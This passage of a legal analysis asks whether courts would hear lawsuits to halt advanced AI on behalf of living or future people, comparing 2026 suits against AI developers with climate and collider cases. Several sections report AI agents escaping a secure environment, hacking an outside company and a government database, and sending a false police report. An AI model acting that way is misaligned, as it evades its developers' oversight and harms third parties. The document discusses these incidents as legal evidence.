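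The judges used this harm as a reason to consider the special nature of the weapons when applying the existing law of war. They did not say that unborn people have rights, though Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued in his dissent that such rights were already part of international law.

The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but it could not say definitively whether it would be illegal in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this main answer, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui decided it with his casting vote. All the judges agreed that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations.

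Agreement about the danger therefore did not lead to a complete ban. The argument shifted to whether a state may accept the danger to protect itself, and the judges had to weigh harm to the whole world, including people not yet born, against the survival of an existing state.

### When the developers see the danger

The collider cases suggest that judges will defer when scientific bodies have found a danger negligible. Only the German order depends on that deference, because the American plaintiffs would have lost anyway for suing agencies that did not control the collider. In 2009, Johnson named artificial intelligence as a possible source of later cases, and some AI developers have since said that it could cause human extinction.

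A warning from the people building a technology is harder to dismiss than an outsider's. In an American court, it would help a plaintiff show a "credible threat", but not that they had sued the right defendant or that a court order would help. In Germany, it would make it hard for the government to argue that experts had practically excluded the harm. It also reverses Johnson's concern about bias, because developers who call their own product dangerous are speaking against their apparent interest, unless they gain from making it sound powerful.

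But a developer's estimate of the probability is still an opinion. The German judges asked for a causal explanation that others could test, and a high estimate without one might fail for the same reason as the collider complaint. Published experiments showing that AI systems evade control, or have the abilities a catastrophe would require, would make a case more like Kalkar, where the parties agreed on the hazard and disputed whether anyone could contain it.

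## What have the lawsuits to halt advanced AI asked for?

Lawyers have begun to use AI developers' own warnings of human extinction against them. In two American lawsuits from 2026, the plaintiffs are asking courts to stop companies from developing new AI models. Four nonprofits are suing five developers in California, and the state of Florida is suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both lawsuits rely on consumer protection law and public nuisance, and neither is based on the rights of future generations.

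### The San Francisco complaint

On 12 November 2026 four consumer and online safety groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They accuse the companies of knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026).

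They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, as listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence;
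- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, by Platkin LLP, the firm of a former New Jersey attorney general, cites both harms that have already happened and a catastrophe that has not. It starts with the past harms. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped a protected environment, reached the internet and hacked an outside company. OpenAI found out days later. The plaintiffs also cite an agent that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

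These incidents put the nonprofits in a better position than the woman who asked German judges to restrict the Large Hadron Collider. She could not coherently explain how the disaster she feared might happen, whereas the nonprofits can show that AI systems have already evaded control. But they still have to explain how a hacked database could lead to mass death.

For the size of the danger they rely mostly on what the companies' leaders have said:

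| Who | What the plaintiffs quote or cite |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" (2015) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A risk of about 25% that AI's future goes "really, really badly" (2025) |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | AI could cause "civilization destruction" (2023) |
| Google DeepMind | General AI is plausible by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" (2025) |
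| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Humanity must keep control over superintelligence |
| Anthropic, to investors | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (November 2026) |

American courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements as evidence, so the nonprofits can submit these without first finding an expert who agrees with them. The statements vary in value. Altman made his remark four years before he became OpenAI's chief executive, and followed it with a line about the great companies people would create in the meantime. Only Amodei's includes a probability, and it covers every way AI's future might go very badly, not just extinction. Anthropic's filing is harder to dismiss as loose talk, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors, but companies also list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves.

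### The nuisance argument and the order sought

None of these quotations identifies a law that the companies have broken. Congress has not regulated advanced AI, so the nonprofits need a general rule broad enough to cover it. They argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. California's civil code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The plaintiffs follow this definition closely, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

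A private plaintiff in California can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in a special way. The Unfair Competition Law may let the nonprofits avoid this requirement, because a plaintiff who qualifies under it can enforce other laws, even ones that would not let the plaintiff sue directly.

The plaintiffs are asking for an injunction and no money. According to ABC News, it would stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) is narrower and refers to advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". An order against every new model would also stop harmless ones, while a narrower order would require someone to decide which models are dangerous.

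Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled.

### Standing under California law

Until 2004 anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then approved a ballot measure that requires private plaintiffs to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" as a result of the practice they challenge.

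A nonprofit that worries about AI has not obviously lost either. The California Supreme Court made it easier for organisations to meet the test in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to the insurer Aetna's attempts to stop doctors in its network from referring patients to outside providers. Its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy and advising members. The court held that this could count as lost money or property, because the association paid for the time and could have used it for something else. It set three conditions:

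- the organisation had a genuine mission before the dispute began;
- it spent the resources in response to a practice that threatened that mission;
- the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit and of preparing for it.

The nonprofits in the AI case say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address threatened harms from the companies' models. If they can prove this, they have suffered a small, recent and easily documented loss, and a few hundred hours of diverted staff time could be enough to get a claim about human extinction into court. They would not need to show that extinction is imminent or that it would affect them more than other people, which the federal climate and collider plaintiffs had trouble showing.

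The companies could reply that a group founded to campaign on AI has diverted no resources, since it would have spent its money on AI anyway. The loss must also result from the practice that the plaintiffs want to stop. Staff who spent last autumn responding to hacking incidents lost that time because of deployed systems, and it is less clear that they lost it because a company hopes to build superintelligence.

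Another reply is that *Aetna* is out of date. The voters took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, and the California judges relied partly on federal decisions about organisations. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the federal rule. A trial judge in San Francisco still has to follow *Aetna*, but the companies could ask California's highest court to reconsider it.

### Why a federal court would be stricter

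*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the abortion drug case described earlier, narrowed the federal rule. The medical associations made nearly the same argument as the nonprofits. They said the Food and Drug Administration's decisions had led them to spend time and money on studies, public education and petitions, at the expense of their other work. The justices replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant does. Otherwise, any group could challenge any policy it disliked by spending a dollar against it.

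The justices left room for some claims of this kind. In 1982 the Court let a housing group sue a landlord who gave Black applicants false information about vacancies, because the lies directly interfered with the group's counselling service. An AI safety group might succeed in the same way if, for example, an AI agent broke into its computers. But if the group has only published reports and warned the public, its case looks much more like the doctors' case.

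Tam Hunt, an AI safety advocate living in Hawaii, sued for an order to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt explained that bills in the state legislature had died early and that it might be too late to act once the harm had occurred. Hunt claimed a personal stake because of specialised expertise in AI safety, but a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing.

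The judge rejected this argument on 17 September 2025, according to Midpage's summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Earlier rulings had held that expertise does not give a person standing and that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The judge let Hunt rewrite and refile the nuisance and product liability claims. The case is a good indication of how a federal court would treat a similar complaint, though Hunt was an individual and had not argued that an organisation had lost money.

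The nonprofits can probably avoid the federal standing test as long as their case stays in state court. Even if the companies moved it to federal court and the judge found that the plaintiffs lacked standing there, the judge would normally have to send the case back, not dismiss it.

### The subscribers who object to a slowdown

People who pay for AI services can get into federal court more easily because they can point to money they have spent. But the subscribers who sued in September 2026 wanted to prevent an agreement to slow AI down.

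On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together so that safety measures could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that rivals who agree to slow down break antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition, and leave customers with less for their money.

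The subscribers also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The subscribers do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

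Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI "could kill us all", but blamed the danger on leaving safety to private deals between powerful companies. The subscribers still have to prove there was a deal, because four executives who publicly say they favour a slowdown have not necessarily agreed with each other on one.

Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem in the essay and suggested that the government mediate between the companies, or at least enable them to talk. An injunction would also avoid the problem, because a company that stops work on a judge's order is not conspiring with its rivals. The companies might therefore have less reason than most defendants to fight such an order, at least if it covered their competitors too.

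### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, tried to use the executives' support for a slowdown against them. He had already sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County circuit court. The ten claims in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cover unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Most of the alleged harm has already happened to users and their victims. For example, the state describes a 16-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and a gunman who consulted it before shooting eight people at Florida State University, two of whom died.

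Extinction has a minor role in the June complaint. The state's lawyers quote Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, in slightly different words from those in the San Francisco complaint. They cite the danger in their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively. A product can be defective under this claim if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the lawyers include "according to them—the extinction of humanity" among the risks. In the next paragraph they turn to what they call the more immediate dangers, suicide and violence. They ask for fines of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, and orders to end the practices described, but they do not ask the court to stop new models.

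OpenAI first responded by moving the case to federal court, arguing that the state's claims raised questions of federal law because they mentioned a federal statute on children's online privacy. On 10 July the state asked the judge to send the case back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court did so in September because it had no jurisdiction over claims under the state's consumer protection law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

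On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The motion also covered the June complaints about children's data and misleading claims, and he asked the judge to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the motion cited several break-ins by OpenAI's agents. The state's lawyers wrote that the defendants had publicly endorsed such an order and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he had meant his statements about slowing down.

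The argument is clever, but Altman had supported a slowdown across the industry, and Florida wanted an order against OpenAI alone. The company could reasonably reply that the order would help its competitors without making anyone safer. It could also object that the June complaint was about ChatGPT's effects on its users and did not ask for a halt to new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report. The pause may not have been a response to the motion. On 26 September, two days before Uthmeier filed it, Fortune reported in a headline that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a secure environment again. A voluntary pause gives the judge less reason to act quickly, but the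 company can end it whenever it chooses. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

### Why an attorney general needs no injury

Florida could sue without showing that anyone had harmed the attorney general's office, because a state enforces its laws for the public. Florida's consumer protection statute lets the office sue if it decides that doing so serves the public interest. Another statute lets it sue in the state's name to end a public nuisance. The office also says it has wide discretion to bring negligence and product liability claims when the public interest requires it. In a press release, the Florida Attorney General said that the state wanted damages "on behalf of the people of Florida".

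This power avoids the problems that defeated Hunt and might defeat the nonprofits on appeal. But elected officials decide whether to bring a case and can drop it if their priorities change. The power also settles only who may sue, so the state still has to prove that OpenAI broke a law and that the order it wants would be a proper remedy.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main complaint is that the company called harmful products safe, especially for children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits address catastrophic risk mostly through the rogue agents, whose actions the states cite as computer crime and as evidence that OpenAI cannot control its products. Iowa also brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Because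 that claim concerns how OpenAI develops AI as well as what it sells, it comes closest to the practices that the nonprofits want to stop.

### Children and the unborn in the filings

Children appear often in these cases, but in a different role than in the climate lawsuits. The young plaintiffs in Germany and Montana said they would have to live longest with decisions adults were making. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has already harmed children who use it, and the state wants age checks, parental consent and warnings. Nobody in these cases argues that AI might take away a ten-year-old's future freedom, although a permanent loss of human control would do so.

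Florida's lawyers use the phrase "future generations" only once in 83 pages, in a quotation from ChatGPT. They give its claim that powerful groups use adoption systems to "breed" future generations as an example of the chatbot's false claims. At the start of their complaint, the nonprofits warn of the deaths of "literally every human being on the planet", but they do not mention the people who would then never be born.

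None of the 2026 cases is known to use *Oposa*, the German climate ruling or any other judgment on future generations. The plaintiffs had little reason to use these judgments because they could already sue without them. The judgments also concern the duties of governments, and the defendants in these cases are companies.

Hunt came closest to using an argument from the climate cases. Besides the nuisance and product claims, Hunt relied on the public trust doctrine, which young people in Hawaii had used to challenge transport emissions. The judge dismissed that claim without letting Hunt amend it, because the doctrine binds the state and OpenAI is a private company.

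## Could anyone get into court for future people over AI?

The 2026 lawsuits over catastrophic AI risk are against companies, whereas the forest and climate plaintiffs mostly sued governments. An AI case modeled on those earlier ones would accuse a government of failing to restrain a technology that might end humanity. A living person would have a fair chance of having that claim heard in Germany or the Philippines, and perhaps in an American state with a constitution like Montana's. US federal courts and the European Court of Human Rights would probably dismiss it without deciding whether the government had done anything wrong. Of these five jurisdictions, only the Philippines has a rule that expressly lets someone sue for people not yet born.

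### How likely must the harm be in a US federal court?

U.S. federal courts hear a claim about future harm only if the harm is likely and near enough to count as an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad. They often spoke to people the government was likely to target, and thought it reasonably likely that officials would intercept those conversations. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". It also refused to count the money the plaintiffs had spent on keeping their conversations private, since otherwise anyone could gain standing to sue by paying to avoid a danger that might never arrive. The same reasoning would apply to a person who built a shelter against an AI catastrophe.

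A year later the Court used looser wording in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, in which an anti-abortion group challenged an Ohio law against false campaign statements. It said future harm is enough to sue if the harm is certainly impending or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur. The choice between these phrases could decide an AI case. Nobody can show that extinction is certainly impending, but several heads of AI companies have described a risk that most people would call substantial. In *Hunt v. OpenAI*, the Hawaii case, the judge used only the stricter phrase. In the order, as Midpage reproduces it, the judge emphasized the repeated uses of "could" and "may" in Hunt's complaint and called the harms too speculative.

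The Supreme Court has never said how probable a substantial risk has to be. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that Article III, the part of the US Constitution that defines the federal courts' power, sets no threshold. It says judges should instead ask who should decide whether a given probability is enough, and that *Clapper* matters only where nobody can tell whether the challenged policy has reached the plaintiffs. That would help an AI plaintiff, because everyone is exposed to the danger and the uncertainty is about whether it will materialise. But the article concedes that its proposals conflict with some of what the Court has said, and a trial judge has to follow the Court.

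### A one in 129,000 risk and a 1% risk

The most useful precedent on small probabilities is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2006 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The EPA had let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The council, an environmental group with nearly half a million members, said the agency had allowed more than an international treaty permitted. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

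The judges changed their minds about standing within six months. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006) records that they dismissed the case in March 2006 because the health risk was too speculative. They had found the risk trivial over a single year, but the EPA's own expert then told them that a lifetime was the right measure. By that measure, the rule gave each person about a 1 in 129,000 chance of nonfatal skin cancer by the EPA's estimate, or 1 in 200,000 by the pesticide industry's. In August the judges held that either figure was enough for standing and inferred that two to four of the group's members would develop cancer, but the group then lost on the merits.

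Suppose a judge accepted that there is a 1% chance of AI killing everyone within thirty years. For a group of 500,000 members, the two dangers compare like this:

| | Pesticide rule | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000 over a lifetime | 1 in 100 over thirty years |
| Average number of victims in the group | 2.5 to 3.9 | 5,000 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | 92% to 98% | 1% |

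Each member's risk from AI is between 1,290 and 2,000 times larger, and the harm is death instead of a treatable cancer. A 1% risk over thirty years is about 1 in 3,000 each year, so even one year's risk is more than forty times the lifetime risk that the judges accepted. If better regulation could remove only a tenth of the total AI risk, that reduction would still be over a hundred times the risk they accepted.

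The government's best reply is based on the last row of the table. Skin cancers strike people separately, so a large enough group will almost certainly include some victims, but extinction strikes everybody or nobody, so adding members to a group does not make it likelier that one of them will be hurt. The D.C. Circuit generally requires a "substantial probability" of injury. When the consumer group Public Citizen challenged rules on tyre pressure monitors soon afterwards, the court required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. A 1% chance clearly meets the first requirement but may not meet the second.

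Sturkie and Logan (2011) examined four of the court's decisions on such claims from November 2006 to January 2008 and found that its analysis varied with the type of dispute. David Sentelle, who became chief judge in February 2008, had repeatedly criticised treating increased risk as an injury. Other appeals courts disagree with one another, and the 2006 opinion lists rulings from the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits on one side and from the Eighth on the other. The Ninth, which covers California and Hawaii, was among the more generous to such claims.

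Even so, proving the risk would be a bigger obstacle than its size. Both sides in the pesticide case relied on a single quantitative model, built by the EPA's expert, and each step from the pesticide to the tumour was familiar science. No government agency has a comparable model for AI, and the government would not accept that the risk was 1% just because a chief executive said so. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume the alleged facts are true, but need not accept bare conclusions. The Hawaii judge thought Hunt's harms were "conclusory" and depended on a long chain of possibilities.

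### A harm that everyone shares

The government might also argue, as it did in the collider case, that extinction cannot injure anyone in particular. *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 climate case, largely answers this. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a plaintiff needs a personal stake, and according to a commentary on FindLaw, a plaintiff can have one even if a vast number of other people have a similar stake. Massachusetts was losing its own coastline, and it did not matter that every other coastal state was losing land too. By the same reasoning, a person's own death is a personal injury even if everyone else dies on the same day.

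*Hunt* suggests that trial judges will look for a more individual harm. The judge faulted Hunt for failing to show how AI would affect him differently from other people in Hawaii. However, Hunt's complaint was largely about jobs, tourism and culture, and the judge did not have to decide whether a threat to the plaintiff's life would be personal enough.

The judge also found that Hunt could not rely on *Massachusetts* to show that a court order would help, because no statute gave him the kind of procedural right that loosened the test in that case. The judge reasoned that if an order kept OpenAI out of Hawaii, its competitors could still offer comparable systems there. In October 2025 OpenAI repeated its objections on injury and redress, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

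### The missing statute

Suing the federal government would change the redress problem but not make it easier. The plaintiff's injury would come from companies that the government had failed to control, and the judge would need something to order officials to do. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), a consumer objected that the Department of Agriculture let people eat cattle too sick to walk, which might have had mad cow disease. The Second Circuit allowed the claim although inspectors had not yet found the disease in the United States. So a plaintiff can have standing over a government's failure to guard against a danger that may not be present. But the department already had the power to ban the meat, whereas Congress has not yet regulated AI, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026. No agency has a general power to stop a company from training a dangerous model, so nobody can ask a court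 to order an agency to do so.

A plaintiff would not need an order that removed much of the danger. Cutting the 1% risk by one part in 1,290 would lower each person's risk by as much as the risk the EPA estimated in the pesticide case. It would be harder to show that the order would reduce the danger at all. If American developers slowed down and less careful foreign ones took the lead, the risk might rise. Judges can see that less pesticide means fewer cancers, but AI experts disagree about whether a restriction in one country would raise or lower the danger.

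The best federal plaintiff would therefore be a state that could show a loss of its own and sue under an AI statute, which Congress has yet to pass. Bradford Mank's *Should States Have Greater Standing Rights Than Ordinary Citizens?* showed that *Massachusetts* was the first case in which the Supreme Court clearly made standing easier for states than for individuals, though the Court did not explain when or by how much. Later rulings have been mixed. In 2023 the justices let Missouri challenge the cancellation of student debt but refused to let Texas challenge the government's decision not to arrest more immigrants. The Texas case is closer to an AI lawsuit, because a state suing over AI would also be complaining that federal officials were too lenient with someone else.

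If AI agents broke into a state's computers, the state could ask for compensation, but to get an injunction it would have to show that it was likely to suffer again. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1983 to a man whom Los Angeles police had choked, and who could not show that they would probably choke him again. The state might get an order about hacking, but it would need separate evidence of a coming catastrophe to get an order about that. The rule against speculative harm applies to governments too. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which the United States tried to stop Michigan from suing fossil fuel companies. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Michigan* (2026) explains that the harm depended on future events that might never happen.

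Congress could make this easier by writing a citizen suit into an AI law, as it did in many environmental laws, so that private people could enforce it when officials did not. However, the Associated Press article *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’* (Phillis, 2026) describes four pending cases in which defendants argue that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the president and federal agencies may enforce federal law. One defendant is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the civil rights group NAACP accuses of running gas turbines near Memphis without permits to power a data centre. The Trump administration supports the company and says that cutting the power would harm national security. If these defendants win, Congress might be able to regulate AI but not to let the public enforce the rules.

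Practising lawyers have been sceptical too. In September 2026, Law360 ran an article on whether anyone could sue to prevent a disaster that AI executives themselves say is possible, headlined "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say". *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who is not a lawyer, suggested that building a technology that could kill huge numbers of people might already be illegal under American law, but that the bar for a reckless endangerment or public nuisance case was quite high. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a complaint against OpenAI about AI's risks to humanity, telling the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

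### A state with a constitution like Montana's

The obvious plaintiff in Montana would be a young resident, as in *Held*. Montana allows preventive suits and applies a looser test of standing than federal courts do, so that person could overcome the imminence and redress requirements that would probably end a federal case.

But the right is to a clean and healthful environment. An engineered disease that spread through air and water might fall under it. A permanent loss of human control over government and industry probably would not, because it could leave rivers and forests unharmed. A plaintiff might turn to the constitution's rights to defend one's life and to seek safety and health, but no plaintiff has tested those rights against a danger like this one.

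The plaintiff would also need something for the judge to strike down. The *Held* plaintiffs had a statute that forbade officials to consider the climate. The nearest equivalent is Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, under which the state may restrict private use of computing only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Preventing human extinction is surely a compelling interest, so the Act requires officials to justify a limit on AI but doesn't forbid one, and a challenge to it would be weaker than the one in *Held*. If the plaintiff complained only that Montana had passed no law on dangerous AI, the judge would have to order the legislature to write one, which is close to the supervised plan that Judge Seeley refused to order.

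California has most of the leading developers, but its constitution has no comparable environmental right. Pennsylvania has gone furthest towards including the unborn. In 2021 its Supreme Court held that the state's public natural resources belong to the people in common, including future generations. A guardian for future generations could argue that they already have property at stake, though only in things like public land, water and air.

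### Germany

Anyone living in Germany could bring a complaint about a threat to their own life, because *Neubauer* allows complaints about harm that affects everybody, and about harm that is years away if the state's present conduct sets it irreversibly in motion.

The "irreversibly" requirement is harder to meet for AI than for carbon dioxide. With a carbon budget, judges could see the damage accumulating. The German government could argue that nothing it has done about AI is final and that parliament can still pass a stricter law next year. The complainant would have to show that there is a point after which no law would help, and that the country may reach it without knowing.

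The collider order of 2010 is the closest German precedent. Its rule that a graver harm can be less probable and still count would help a complainant, who would still have to give a coherent account of the disaster that other experts can examine. Courts have not yet tested whether records of AI agents that escaped their developers' control are evidence for the whole sequence of events leading to the disaster or only for its first steps.

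Another open question is whether Germany is the right defendant. The EU's 2024 AI Act already covers the most capable general models, and the European Commission supervises their developers. The government would say it has handed this job to the EU. In its 2021 order, the court did not let Germany excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions, but a transfer of power to the EU is a stronger excuse. The complainant could still ask the court to make Germany press for stricter EU rules, as the woman who feared the collider wanted it to press CERN. The judges in her case did not decide in 2010 whether the state owes anyone such efforts.

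A three-judge panel could also refuse the complaint without a full decision, as panels do with most complaints. Someone suing only for people not yet born would fail whatever the evidence, because the court held in 2021 that future people have no basic rights to assert.

### The European Court of Human Rights

Someone bringing an AI case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg would do best to live in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the applicant and a leading developer would both be on the territory of the state being sued. This avoids the rule that defeated the Portuguese children's claims against foreign governments. The United States has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so an applicant in Lisbon or Athens who feared a model built in California could complain only that their own government had failed to protect them.

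The applicant would first have to lose in the British courts, and then to establish victim status with "reasonable and convincing evidence". In 1995 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications, used that standard to turn away residents of French Polynesia who objected to France's nuclear tests in the Pacific because they feared cancer and contamination. The commission thought they had not substantiated the danger to themselves. The AI applicant would have to meet the same standard for a future system that is much less well understood than a nuclear explosion.

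The unborn cannot apply to the court. An association could not rely on the route used in KlimaSeniorinnen, because the judges tied it to the special features of climate change. They might create a similar route for AI, since their reasons partly apply to it. The harm would affect everybody, the evidence is technical, and a group can present it better than one person can. But the judges wanted to avoid opening the court to anyone with a general concern about public policy, and each new exception makes that harder. If an applicant did get through, causation would be a smaller problem than in Washington, because in the Swiss case it was enough that reasonable measures could have reduced the risk.

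### The Philippines

Under the 2010 rules that followed *Oposa*, any citizen of the Philippines could bring the case on behalf of generations yet unborn. The rules require the case to involve an environmental law or right, which raises the same difficulty as in Montana. Extinction would easily be widespread enough for the writ of *kalikasan*, but the court would still have to accept that it was environmental damage.

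A citizen could avoid the environmental rules by bringing an ordinary constitutional case. In such cases, the Philippine Supreme Court can relax standing for concerned citizens who raise an issue of "transcendental importance" that it ought to settle early. Human survival should qualify, though no one seems to have tried this with AI. *Segovia* shows that relaxed standing does not make up for the lack of a legal duty. The petitioner would have to identify a government decision that was a grave abuse of discretion. Because none of the leading developers is based in the Philippines, officials could plausibly answer that they had no real power over the danger.

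Justice Leonen, who wanted to restrict suits for the unborn, would ask whether the people represented might have conflicting interests. In a suit to prevent extinction by AI, they might, because the suit would seek to restrict AI, and people born in 2100 might have wanted the medicines that a restriction delayed. The conflict is less obvious than in a logging case, since nobody born later could benefit from extinction itself.

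| Forum | Strongest plaintiff | What helps | What blocks | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | A state with its own loss, suing under a future AI statute | A shared harm can count, and so can a small risk | Speculative causes, doubtful redress, no statute | Whether an all-or-nothing 1% risk is "substantial" |
| A state like Montana | A young resident | Preventive suits and looser redress | The right covers the environment, and there may be no law to strike down | Whether an AI catastrophe is environmental harm |
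| Germany | Any resident | Harm may be distant and shared, and a graver danger needs less probability | The complaint must explain how the harm would happen | Whether known AI incidents are enough, and whether the EU is responsible |
| European Court of Human Rights | A UK resident who has lost in the British courts | Living people can sometimes rely on future harm | Strict victim status, and no suits for the public at large | Whether the judges would extend the climate route for associations |
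| Philippines | Any citizen, also for the unborn | Citizen suits and "transcendental importance" | The need for a specific duty that the government broke | Whether either route covers AI |

### What would unborn plaintiffs add?

Unborn plaintiffs would not help get the case admitted in four of the five forums, and in the fifth, the Philippines, a living citizen could bring it without them. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within decades, so a child who is ten in 2026 can argue that it threatens her own life. Unborn plaintiffs would matter for admission only if the danger were certain to spare everyone now alive, for example if people gave up control to AI so gradually that nobody lost anything important before 2130.

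A guardian for later generations could also argue that harm becomes more likely over a longer period. Mank wrote in 2009 that a court might refuse standing for a harm with less than a 50% chance of occurring in the plaintiff's lifetime, and representing people who will live later would lengthen that period. But at a constant risk of 1 in 3,000 a year, the chance of a catastrophe passes 50% only after about 2,080 years. A judge would almost certainly not call that imminent, and the danger from AI is unlikely to stay constant for that long.

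Mank argued mainly for letting states sue on behalf of their future citizens. He thought unelected federal judges were better placed than politicians to protect people who cannot vote. American law already recognises that a state has its own interest in its citizens' health and safety, and Mank saw a good case that this interest covers citizens not yet born. Several states also hold natural resources in trust for future generations, and he wanted federal courts to be generous about standing when a state sues to protect them. He relied on *Massachusetts*, where the Supreme Court had considered sea-level projections up to 2100.

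Mank's argument that a state can sue on behalf of future generations is the best one available for bringing the unborn into federal court, because a state already exists and will probably still exist when they are born. Nobody has to appoint a guardian, and voters can remove an attorney general who represents future generations badly. But the argument is harder to use for AI, because Mank was writing about natural resources, not human survival. The Supreme Court also repeated in 2023 that a state cannot sue the federal government merely as the protector of its citizens. That bar does not apply to suits against AI companies, but a state may not need the argument there, since Florida has shown that an attorney general can sue a company in state court without mentioning future generations.

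American judges sometimes let a person speak for people nobody can yet identify. When a company that sold asbestos goes bankrupt, the judge can appoint a representative for those who will fall ill and make claims years later. But the company's bankruptcy is already before the court, so the representative does not have to prove standing to start a case, as someone suing over AI would.

Future people would matter more to how a judge weighs the harm, once somebody else has standing, than to standing itself. Counting them makes the loss much larger than the deaths of eight billion living people, and it weakens the argument that the living have accepted the risk in return for the benefits. Listing them as plaintiffs in *Juliana*, however, gave the government something to attack and won the young people nothing. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *No standing before the law* argues that parties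 in environmental cases should stop invoking the rights of future generations, because intergenerational justice is useful in making policy but harmful in court. That goes too far for Germany or South Korea, where concern for future generations strengthened claims brought by living people. In an American AI case, a careful lawyer would include future people in the account of the harm but not list them as plaintiffs.

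## If a court heard such a claim, could it succeed?

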